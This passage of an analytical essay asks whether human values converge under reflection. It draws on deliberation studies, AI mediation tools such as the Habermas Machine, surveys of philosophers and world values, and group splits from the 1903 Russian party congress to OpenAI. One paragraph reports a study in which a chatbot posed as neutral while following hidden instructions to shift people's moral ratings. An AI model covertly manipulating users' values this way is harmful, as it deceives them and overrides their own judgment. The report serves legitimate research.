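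The result changes if something attracts the walkers to a common point. Suppose that before each random step, each walker moves 10 per cent of the way towards it. This shrinks the gap between them to 0.9 of its size and the squared gap to 0.81. If *D* is the average squared gap, the next one is 0.81*D* + 2, so *D* eventually settles at 2/0.19 = 10.5. That makes the typical gap 3.2, however far apart the walkers started. The table compares several versions for walkers who begin together.

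| What happens at each step | Typical gap after 10 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random steps | 4.5 | 141 |
| Random steps with a correlation of 0.9 between the walkers | 1.4 | 45 |
| 10% pull towards a common point | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1% pull towards a common point | 4.3 | 10 |
| 10% pull towards two points that are 100 apart | 65 | 100 |

The correlated steps represent people who hear the same arguments and react to them in similar ways. Walkers with correlated steps drift apart more slowly, but they never stop. In the long run, even a weak pull towards a common point keeps walkers closer together than a strong correlation does. If each walker is pulled towards a different point, they end up about as far apart as those points, even though they started with identical views.

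Anyone who describes reflection as a random walk therefore assumes that nothing pulls people towards the same values, which is the point in dispute. Moral realists believe that the truth does, at least for people who reason well. Others think that shared human needs do. Ines and Tomas, whose rankings of experiences are settled but different, are like walkers with two different destinations. The random walk will seem a natural comparison to someone who already doubts that there is a common pull, but it gives nobody else a reason to doubt it.

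Views may not move in small steps, either. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes a spectrum of what might happen if people had to restate their values in the terms of a new and better understanding of the world. At one end, very similar values might end up far apart because the restatement is sensitive to small details. At the other, very different values might turn out to concern aspects of the same underlying thing and end up close together. A random walk from a shared starting point can represent the first possibility but not the second.

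With a 1 per cent pull, the typical gap after ten steps is 4.3, compared with 4.5 with no pull. If people have taken only the first few steps of moral reflection, nobody could tell these cases apart by measuring how much people disagree today. A more useful test would be to find people who start far apart, give them the same information and time to think, and see whether they move closer together.

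## Evidence on how values change with deliberation, expertise and time

Nobody has observed idealized preferences, because nobody has learned every relevant fact or reflected for a thousand years. Researchers can only study people who discuss a question for a weekend, work on it throughout a career, or live in a country whose values are changing. These studies are stronger evidence about whether values converge when they more closely resemble a proper test of convergence.

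A proper test needs participants who start with very different values, get the same facts, have plenty of time to think, and face no pressure to conform. People who agree only to avoid embarrassment have not changed their values. A control group that answered the same questions without deliberating would show which changes would have happened anyway.

The researchers would also have to measure values separately from opinions about policy. Suppose two people care equally about low-paid workers, but one supports a higher minimum wage and the other doesn't because he expects it to destroy jobs. Better evidence about its effect on jobs could lead them to agree on the policy without changing either person's values.

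Pressure can make people's values appear to converge. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a 2026 study, people rated an immoral event from 1 to 9 and then discussed it with a chatbot that presented itself as neutral. The chatbot had hidden instructions to raise any rating below 5 and lower any rating above 5. If it succeeded, people who began at 2 and 8 would end up closer together whatever the merits of the case. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want models of value that can distinguish changes people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by manipulation or outside pressure. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a benchmark for the related task of distinguishing beneficial AI influence from harmful influence.

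### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) studies this event, called America in One Room. The voters read briefing materials that people with opposing views had checked, talked in randomly assigned groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed. They never had to reach a joint decision. Before and after the event, each voter privately rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

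On 26 proposals, most Democrats with an opinion began on one side and most Republicans on the other, and at least 15 per cent of each party gave the most extreme rating. The parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of these, and the researchers counted 19 of the changes as significant. Across all 26, the average gap fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, so about three quarters of it remained. The table shows the average ratings for four of the proposals.

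| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

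The parties seldom settled on a position midway between their original views. Democrats already opposed admitting fewer refugees and became more opposed, but Republicans moved further in the same direction. Both parties became less favourable to the savings bond, and Democrats moved further. One would expect this pattern if people were responding to arguments rather than compromising.

Voters who started at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals. They could move in only one direction, so careless answers on the second questionnaire would have produced some of this convergence. But the convergence was significantly larger than in the control group on every proposal, which careless answers alone would not explain.

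The weekend did well at giving participants shared facts and freedom from pressure, but less well at measuring their values, because they rated policies. Democrats worried about the cost of some economic proposals and about setting a single minimum wage for places with different conditions. They could have had both worries without caring any less about the poor. The shift in views on immigration is harder to interpret. Many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances. These accounts may have led others to give immigrants' interests more weight, or may only have taught them what life is like for undocumented people.

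Fishkin and colleagues expected the largest changes where people had heard only one side. The results fit this expectation, because the parties moved significantly closer on only 5 of the 21 less polarized proposals. If their explanation is right, the effect may disappear once everyone has heard both sides.

Most of the change in policy views did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from liberal to conservative. Ten months later, the scores had moved a long way back toward where they started, and the lasting effect seemed to disappear when the researchers compared participants with the control group. However, when asked about their voting intentions a year later, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group.

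The researchers point out that fading does not matter much for consulting the public, since the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. It matters more for an extrapolation procedure. A designer who wanted to act on participants' considered views would have to choose between the views they held on the Sunday afternoon and those they held the following July, after a bitter election campaign and months among their usual friends and news sources.

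Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since used the same method on AI. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers October 2025 discussions of a Colorado law's rules on automated decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing. The lab compared the participants, 202 from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The following month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine or finance, but became open to this if the agent had to ask for approval before finalizing an action. They also preferred agents that ask users about their norms to agents that assume them. People with very different values could support both safeguards, because each leaves the disputed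 choice to the user.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Discussion can also push people apart. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Residents of Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met separately. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also agreed more with one another.

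This is group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme when they talk to each other. Sunstein gives two causes. People adjust their opinions to fit in with the group, and they hear more arguments for the side they already favour. Conformity is unlikely to be the whole explanation in Colorado, because opinions also became more extreme when people stated them anonymously.

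The second cause can affect even people who weigh every argument fairly. Suppose an issue has five equally good arguments on each side. Each person in Boulder knows three liberal arguments and one conservative one, a liberal lead of two. When they pool what they know, they have all five liberal arguments but only two conservative ones, so the lead grows to three. In Colorado Springs the reverse happens. If the two groups had met, everyone would have heard all ten arguments and neither side would have had a lead.

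The Colorado experiment is therefore weak evidence that fully informed people would diverge, because people in the two cities heard different things. It gives us more reason to worry about how a procedure gets people to reflect. People who reflect mainly with those who already agree with them could sincerely approve of the views they reach, yet be further from everyone else than when they started.

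### Statements written by an AI mediator

The Habermas Machine is an AI system that helps small groups find common ground (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). It is named after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Each member of a group, usually of five, writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. Members criticize the winning statement in private, and the system then writes revised versions for them to rank.

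In experiments, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But people can endorse the same statement and still disagree on the question. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a "settled disagreement". Ruth and Daniel, for example, could both sign a paragraph saying that pain and consent matter and that reasonable people weigh them differently.

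The researchers therefore also asked for people's positions before and after each discussion. They measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages for and against. A group split three to two scores 20, and if one person joins the majority it scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, which is what one such switch in every five discussions would produce. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge.

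Views did change, but in 60.3 per cent of responses collected after each discussion, participants said theirs had not. Each discussion took about 15 minutes, without experts or fact-checking. Participants wrote in private, which reduced the pressure from other members, but everyone saw a statement presented as their group's opinion and chosen by a system trained to win their approval. Those who liked the final statement more also moved further towards the others' original positions.

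A separate test provides better evidence of convergence. Two hundred people, chosen to represent the British population, discussed nine questions in small groups over three weeks. On five of the questions, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but opinion on Brexit did not change. The groups never met, so they could not have put pressure on one another, and the researchers found no sign that biased statements explained the shifts.

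But people can shift in the same direction without agreeing more. As support for easier asylum rose from 39 to 51 per cent, the assembly went from a clear majority not supporting it to an almost even split. Small groups can also become more united while the population becomes more divided, if some groups settle on yes and others on no.

The system's designers partly determine what counts as common ground. Minority opinions received 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and 36 per cent in the revised ones. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note that designers could deliberately amplify minority voices by changing how the system combines the rankings. Researchers tried several rules in an earlier version of the system, from weighing everyone's preferences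 equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member.

Others question whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. Pol.is, an older system, maps where people disagree instead of writing one statement for everybody. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate for people, since reading and replying takes so much time. But if representatives reach agreement on people's behalf, the people themselves have not reflected, so any convergence is a prediction about them.

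Tessler and colleagues' follow-up also describes a much longer deliberation, over how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States. The old system considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Critics objected that this might be unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. Twenty years of consultation with patients, doctors and others produced a new formula that weighed ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. But a formula with ten factors can satisfy people who would each have chosen different weights, so their praise does not show that they came to value the same things.

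### Asking which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to ask about values directly. They collected descriptions of values from 500 Americans on "values cards", each tied to a context, such as a user asking a chatbot for advice about abortion. Participants then judged whether one card was wiser than another in the same context. Each judgement becomes an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one, and together the arrows form a "moral graph".

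Suppose Daniel's card for advising a reluctant patient is about how much pain the patient will suffer, and Ruth's is about whether the patient understands the choice. If Daniel decides that an adviser would become wiser by moving from his card to Ruth's, they agree on something more basic than a policy. If each draws the arrow towards their own card, the graph shows exactly where they still disagree.

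The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, describes "bridging effects" on divisive topics. On three deliberately divisive prompts, 89.1 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the resulting graph was fair.

These results are encouraging, but neither percentage measures how many people adopted the same values. People can consider an election fair even if they voted for the loser. The choice of context also makes agreement easier. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong and someone who thinks it is a right might both say that a wise adviser helps a frightened teenager find people she trusts. They would agree about how a chatbot should talk to her but still disagree about abortion.

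In their later work, Edelman and colleagues argue for "thick models of value", which would record people's reasons as well as their rankings. One group might rank free speech above moderation because it helps people find the truth, while another might rank moderation higher because it protects dignity. Researchers could then see whether people's views had changed because of an argument or merely drifted. Edelman and colleagues describe this approach as still mostly theoretical, so it has not yet provided a better test of convergence.

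### People who reflect for a living

Moral philosophers still disagree about values, even though they have reflected on them for far longer than anyone at a weekend event and know many of the same arguments. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers. About 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. About 31 per cent chose consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37 per cent chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Some chose more than one.

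Philosophers agreed more about one well-known case than about these theories. In that case, 63 per cent said to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and 13 per cent said not to. In a related case, 22 per cent would push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and 56 per cent would not.

The survey is some of the best evidence against expecting reflection to produce agreement, but it was taken at one time, so it does not show whether the philosophers agreed more or less when they began. Philosophers also build careers by defending distinctive positions, so their profession may preserve disagreements that private reflection would remove. And a few decades is very short compared with the reflection that extrapolation procedures would involve.

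Long training in philosophy may not make moral judgements stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as those of the other groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including one on whether it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

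A follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. Neither this reflection nor expertise on the specific issue reduced the effects of order and wording. If the order in which philosophers see two cases can change the principles they accept, two people who start with the same values might end up with different ones after reflection just because they read the same books in a different order. However, the pause was brief, and a person who returned to the cases many times in every order might settle on a stable view.

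### Values in different countries

Surveys that cover decades can show whether countries' values become more alike as people grow richer and better educated. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, tolerance and authority since 1981. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker, 2000) used its data from 65 societies and found that economic development goes with a shift from absolute norms towards more tolerant, trusting and participatory values. But a society's religious or communist past continued to affect its values, so countries at the same level of wealth could still differ because one was historically Protestant and another Orthodox or Confucian.

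Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested for convergence more directly in *Worldwide Divergence of Values*. They analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had grown further apart globally, but neighbouring countries had become more alike. The global gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

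Both findings can be true. Suppose the share of people who hold some tolerant attitude rises from 40 to 80 per cent in one country and from 30 to 45 per cent in another. Both countries have moved in the direction that modernization theory predicts, but the gap between them has grown from 10 percentage points to 35. The gap will close if the second country is changing more slowly and eventually catches up, but it will remain if that country's history is leading it towards different values. Forty years of data are not enough to tell which is happening, though neighbouring countries have grown more alike, which suggests that something other than wealth is affecting their values.

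These surveys measure values more directly than a rating of the minimum wage does, but they do not follow the same people as they reflect. Different people answer in each wave, and younger respondents have replaced many older ones who have died. People in different countries also have different schools, laws and news, and some face punishment for unpopular opinions. Jackson and Medvedev's result is strong evidence that prosperity and global communication will not make everyone's values alike within a few decades. It is much weaker evidence about what a Pakistani and a Dane would think after years of discussion with the same information.

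### Disagreement that survives the facts

In *How to Argue about Disagreement*, Doris and Plakias (2008) look for real moral disagreements that would survive agreement on the facts. They ask whether a disagreement has a "defusing explanation", one that traces it to ignorance, bias, irrationality or some other failing that better conditions would remove.

Doris and Plakias's main example is the culture of honour in the American South, studied by the psychologists Nisbett and Cohen. In one experiment, employers across the country received letters from a job applicant who admitted to a conviction. Some letters described killing a man in a fight over an insult to the applicant's honour, and others described theft. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones to the killing but not to the theft, so they were not simply more forgiving of criminals. Doris and Plakias doubt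 that northerners and southerners disagree about what happened in such fights, or that either side reasons worse, so they think the disagreement may well be fundamental.

In one study, American and Chinese participants considered an official who could prevent a deadly riot by punishing an innocent man. The Americans were more likely than the Chinese participants to condemn the official for punishing him. The story states what will happen if the official refuses, so the disagreement is less likely to come from different expectations about the outcome.

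Someone who expects convergence can still look for a difference in the facts. Letting an insult pass may make a man an easy target in one town but not in another, so the insult may do more harm in the first. Southerners may also have inherited attitudes that made sense when herders had to defend their animals without help from the law, and might drop them after thinking about where they came from. In the riot case, participants may not fully accept the outcome the story stipulates. Doris and Plakias present their conclusion as tentative, and nobody gave the employers every relevant fact and years to reconsider. Their examples make it plausible that some disagreements would survive agreement on the facts, but don't show which ones would also survive long reflection.

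### How far the evidence reaches

The table compares what researchers measured with the ways in which each kind of evidence falls short of a proper test.

| Evidence | What researchers measured | Main shortcoming as a test of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room | Policy views | The changes mostly faded within a year |
| Boulder and Colorado Springs | Policy views | The two sides heard different arguments |
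| Habermas Machine | Approval of wording, and policy views | Discussions were very short |
| Moral graph | Judgements about which values are wiser | High ratings for fairness are not shared values |
| Philosophers | Theories and judgements about cases | The profession may reward disagreement |
| World Values Survey | Values | Nobody gave people the same facts or time to reflect |
| Honour and riot cases | Moral judgements | Nobody tested whether they would survive reflection |

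Most of the movement towards agreement is therefore in policy views or in approval of a text. The moral graph is a partial exception, because its participants compared values. Studies that look at values more directly mostly find lasting disagreement, but they also give participants the least help in reflecting. So the evidence doesn't settle whether people's values would converge if they had more help.

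Disagreement that persists today could still end in agreement, even if the measurements were perfect. The average gap between the parties in Dallas fell from 3.9 to 3.0 over one weekend. If every further weekend removed the same share of the remaining gap, it would be 2.3 after two weekends and about 0.3 after ten. If each weekend instead closed only a third as much as the one before, the gap would never fall below about 2.5. Both patterns fit the observed change exactly, as would one in which the parties later moved apart.

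A study could start to distinguish these possibilities by bringing the same people back many times and asking about their values as well as their policies. Ruth and Ines could take part, both given the same evidence about what the lives of new happy beings would be like. If their views kept getting closer between meetings as well as during them, Ines would have some reason to expect agreement. If their views stopped getting closer and neither could name a fact or argument the other had missed, waiting for agreement would seem a much worse plan.

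## Why committed groups split when they define their goal

Ruth and Ines could work together for years without agreeing about happy beings who do not yet exist, as long as nobody has to decide whether the AI should create any. When somebody decides, one of them will lose. Whether she leaves will depend on how bad the other's interpretation of the goal seems to her and what else she could do.

### When members stay and when they leave

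As a simple model, suppose a member assigns a value of 1 to a project that follows their own reading of the shared ideal and *v* to one that follows the rival reading. Leaving is worth *d*, and the member expects their own reading to prevail with probability *p*. While the ideal is vague, staying is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*v*, so the member stays as long as this is at least *d*.

Say a member has a 0.5 chance (*p*) of getting the goal they want, which is worth 1 to them. Staying after losing is worth 0.3 (*v*), and leaving is worth 0.5 (*d*). Before the goal is written down, staying is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the member stays. If the text then goes against them, staying is worth only 0.3, so they leave, although their values are the same as before. If *v* had been 0.6, they would have stayed. A precise text therefore splits a group only when some members would rather leave than stay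 after losing.

Overconfidence can make a group look more united than it is. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.3. If two factions each believe they have an 80 per cent chance of prevailing, staying is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 to everyone. Members may seem more committed than they would if they expected an even contest, but the losing faction will still leave.

Whether the losers could reverse the decision later also matters. If they had a 40 per cent chance of doing so, the value of defeat, *v*, would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, and they would stay to continue the argument. Without that chance, *v* would be 0.3. The losers would have no such chance if the decision set a powerful AI's aims and nobody could change them afterwards.

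The model ignores that people also join and leave groups for office, money and friends. A split that follows a definition may therefore have had another cause. Checking who left and what they had just lost helps to identify it.

### One clause in the rules of a Russian party

The Bolsheviks and Mensheviks began as factions of one Marxist party, the Russian Social-Democratic Labour Party, which held its second congress in Brussels and London in the summer of 1903. According to the party's minutes, Lenin said at an early session that it was amazing anyone should expect a split over the programme. The minutes of the final vote show he was right about the programme, since everyone present voted for it except the delegate Akimov, who abstained.

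The delegates then split over the first clause of the rules, which defined who counted as a member. Lenin wanted every member to take part personally in one of the party's organisations. Julius Martov, until then his close ally, wanted to require only regular personal assistance under the direction of one of those organisations. The party was illegal, so the clause would determine how far membership extended beyond its secret core.

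Much of the argument recorded in the party's minutes was about facts. Georgy Plekhanov, the senior Russian Marxist, thought Lenin's wording would keep out intellectuals who disliked discipline. Leon Trotsky expected it to let them in, because student societies lasted for years while strikes and migration constantly broke up workers' groups. The two sides also disagreed about whether it was worse to admit someone wrongly or to exclude someone wrongly. Lenin would rather deny the title of member to ten people who did the work than give it to one chatterer. Another delegate, Kostrov, worried more about workers who handed out leaflets and went to prison without belonging to any organisation. He said that excluding them would leave the party with generals and no army.

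Lenin's wording lost by 28 votes to 23, and Martov's passed by 28 to 22. Akimov voted for Martov's wording although he thought both men wanted a party led by professional revolutionaries, which he considered harmful. He chose the wording he thought less likely to produce one. People who vote for the same exact text can therefore disagree about its purpose without the vote revealing it.

The new clause was not very exact either. Lenin pointed out in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, written the following year, that it could mean either that anyone who helped the party could call themselves a member or that a party organisation could decide who counted as one.

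Lenin lost the vote on the definition but stayed, having told the congress during the debate that a bad clause would not destroy the party. The lasting division came later in the congress, over the editorial board of the party's newspaper, *Iskra*. Lenin wanted to cut the board from six people to three: himself, Plekhanov and Martov. He won, and Martov refused to serve. Lenin's supporters became known as Bolsheviks, from the Russian for "majority", and Martov's as Mensheviks, from the word for "minority".

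### Principle, office and personality in 1903

The historian André Liebich, in *Mensheviks*, gives reasons to doubt that the clause mattered much. Both factions kept the same party programme until 1917, and in 1907 the Mensheviks themselves voted against Martov's definition of a member. Trotsky, in *My Life*, writes that the two wordings made no immediate practical difference, because under either, only members of the underground organisations could vote.

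Personal loyalty explains more. Trotsky sided with Martov because he admired Pavel Axelrod and Vera Zasulich, two of the older editors whom Lenin wanted to remove, and he found Lenin's behaviour "horrible and outrageous". Martov would have kept his own seat, so a simple desire for office does not explain his refusal. But Plekhanov was then allied with Lenin, and the two could have outvoted Martov every time on a board of three.

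Control of the newspaper was also a matter of principle, because the editors would decide what the shared programme required in practice. Before the congress, Trotsky had asked whether Lenin's plan meant a complete dictatorship of the editorial board, and Lenin replied by asking what was wrong with that. People who agreed on every line of the programme could still object to letting Lenin interpret it. Trotsky later decided that his own break with Lenin had been fundamentally political, but by then he had long since joined Lenin's side and had reason to present the quarrel as more than hurt feelings.

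The split between the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks may have created some of the disagreement that people later used to explain it. Lenin wrote in 1904 that any small difference can become a big one if people insist on it and look for its roots, though he blamed Martov's side for doing so. By Liebich's account, each faction came to define itself as the reverse of the other, and their differences look sharper in hindsight than they did at the time. In 1905 some Mensheviks were more radical than the Bolsheviks, and ordinary members pressed their leaders to reunite. A congress in 1906 tried to reunite the factions, but the reunion soon broke down.

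Plekhanov's concessions did not help much, because by favouring one faction they gave the other less reason to stay. According to Lenin, Plekhanov soon argued that a party must sometimes yield to avoid a split, and he brought Martov's allies back onto the board, from which Lenin had already resigned. History Today's *The Bolshevik-Menshevik Split* describes how *Iskra* became a Menshevik paper and Lenin set about building an organisation of his own.

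### The Jewish Labour Bund

The same congress provides a clearer example of people leaving over a definition. The General Jewish Labour Bund, a socialist organisation of Jewish workers in the Russian Empire, had belonged to the party since the party was founded in 1898, with a status the party called autonomous. According to the party's minutes, a Bund speaker objected in 1903 that "autonomy" could mean various things and that "federation" was also too vague. The Bund instead proposed exact rules that would have made it the sole representative of Jewish workers in a federal party. The congress rejected a federal structure by 41 votes to 5, and the Bund walked out.

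The Bund had probably wanted something different from its partners all along. Critics claimed that it had only recently turned to nationalism. According to the party's minutes, the Bund delegate Mark Lieber answered by reading from a pamphlet of 1895, two years before the Bund existed, in which Jewish socialists called for a special Jewish workers' organisation. He added that in 1898 a journal edited by Plekhanov's group had printed the Bund's defence against the same charge without objecting. Lieber was arguing for his own side, but he was citing a dated pamphlet, which is better evidence than memory. For five years the word "autonomous" had let each side expect the party to develop the way that side wanted.

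The Bund could also manage outside the party. It was older than the party and had its own members, newspaper and congresses, so *d* was high. Even so, it rejoined in 1906 without changing its view of what Jewish workers needed.

The Bund's departure affected people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Two other opponents of *Iskra* also left, and the party's minutes show that only 44 of the original 51 votes remained when the congress voted on the editorial board. Most of the delegates who left had voted for Martov's clause. Without them, Lenin had the majority, and Martov's side was much less likely to prevail.

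### One word at Nicaea

A group may choose a precise word to expose a disagreement. In 325 the emperor Constantine summoned bishops to Nicaea, partly to end a dispute over the teaching of Arius, a priest in Alexandria. Arius held that God the Father had created the Son, who therefore had a beginning. His opponents held that the Son was eternal and fully divine.

Athanasius, who attended the council as a young deacon and became the best-known opponent of Arius's views, later described how it chose its wording. The bishops first tried phrases from scripture, such as saying the Son is "from God". Arius's supporters could accept this because they believed that everything is from God. The council therefore adopted *homoousios*, meaning "of one substance" with the Father. The word is not in the Bible, but its advocates wanted it because Arius could not accept it.

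Nearly all the bishops signed. Arius and two bishops refused, and Constantine exiled them. In the model, a threat of exile lowers *d*, the value of refusing. If *d* is only 0.1, a bishop who values the rival creed at 0.3 will sign it, so the signatures are weak evidence of agreement. Eusebius of Caesarea, who had been sympathetic to Arius, signed and wrote to his church that the word did not imply any division of God's substance, and that it meant the Son was unlike any creature and like the Father in every way. Other signatories took it to mean much more.

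The argument continued for more than 50 years, while emperors supported one side and then another. In 360 a council at Constantinople approved a creed that called the Son "like" the Father and banned the language of substance. This vaguer wording did not bring peace, because by then each side knew what the others believed, and many saw the vagueness as a way of letting the wrong side win. Another council confirmed the Nicene position in 381, with the support of the emperor Theodosius.

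Bishops also fought over who would hold the great churches, and an emperor's favour often decided the outcome. Ambition probably explains why some of them changed sides when the emperor did, but it doesn't explain the actions of people such as Athanasius, who went into exile five times when he could have kept his office more easily by compromising.

### OpenAI and the benefit of humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Its founders could all support this without deciding how much money the work would need, who would control it, or how cautious to be. They had to address these questions as the research became more expensive. Elon Musk, one of the founders, left the board in 2018, and the next year OpenAI created a company that could raise money from investors and capped their profits.

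At the end of 2020 a group of senior staff left OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Their leader, Dario Amodei, has since said that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to gather people you trust and pursue your own. The two companies still describe their general aims in similar terms, so the break was over how to pursue the aim and whom to trust with it. Those who left also had unusually good prospects outside, because investors were willing to fund a rival laboratory. Amodei became chief executive, and the founders later became very rich, though they could not have counted on that in 2020. Their departure doesn't show whether they wanted to run their own laboratory or believed they would run one more safely, because either motive would have led them to leave.

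In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. In their letter, the employees complained that the board had told the company's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A director could defend that statement because the nonprofit's duty was to humanity, not the company, but an employee who thought OpenAI was humanity's best chance of getting safe AI would find it absurd.

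Microsoft's offer raised the value of leaving and made the employees' threat to go credible. That threat decided who prevailed, so *p* depended partly on *d*. Many employees also had a strong financial motive, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. The board had explained so little that people could support Altman without having any view about the mission. The crisis is therefore poor evidence of how many employees preferred his reading of the mission.

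OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and held about a quarter of the shares. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests. Supporters could say this gave the mission far more money, while opponents could object that investors would now determine what the mission meant.

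### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued in 2024. Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he accused its leaders of betraying a shared vision of a nonprofit dedicated to benefiting humanity. He wanted the court to make OpenAI return to its nonprofit structure, which would have derailed a planned public share sale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

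On 18 May 2026 a jury decided unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). So after three weeks of testimony, the court still had not ruled on what the founding aim required. Musk promised to appeal.

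The two sides disagree about whether they ever had a hidden difference. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Altman and other founders say Musk knew of the plans for a business all along. OpenAI has published emails from 2017 that partly support this claim, since they show Musk discussing a for-profit company and seeking control of it. If Musk did know, the founders were arguing openly about who would be in charge, and nobody was misled by the words "benefit of humanity". Musk could reply that he had accepted some kind of business but not this one.

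There are also good reasons to suspect commercial rivalry. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, OpenAI argued in its defence that he had tried to hire away its employees for a competing business, but the jury did not need to decide that point. xAI also sued OpenAI over trade secrets, and *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed that case four weeks after the first. But a competitor can be sincere, since someone who believed that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose might well start a rival, and would then profit from winning the argument.

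OpenAI's founding aim could not settle any of these disputes, because each side could honestly appeal to it. That makes it hard to say that defining the aim split the group. Members mostly divided over particular decisions about money, safety and control, and those decisions defined the aim more precisely than its wording did.

### Groups that define their goal and stay together

Many groups survive a vote on something their members care about deeply. In 1992 the Church of England voted to ordain women as priests. Several hundred clergy left, but most opponents stayed. The Church let parishes refuse a woman priest and provided bishops who shared the objectors' view, which made defeat easier to live with. It also offered money to clergy who resigned over the decision, so fear of poverty alone cannot explain why the others stayed.

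The psychologists Fabio Sani and John Todman studied opponents of the change in *Should We Stay or Should We Go?* (2002). Those who thought it contradicted the Church's essence tended to feel less attached to the Church and were more willing to leave. This tendency was weaker among people who felt they could still voice their dissent. The study measured intentions at only one time, so people who already wanted to leave may have become more inclined to see the change as a betrayal. Still, it suggests that people on the losing side judge a decision partly by whether the group remains the one they joined. The model reduces this judgment to a single number, *v*.

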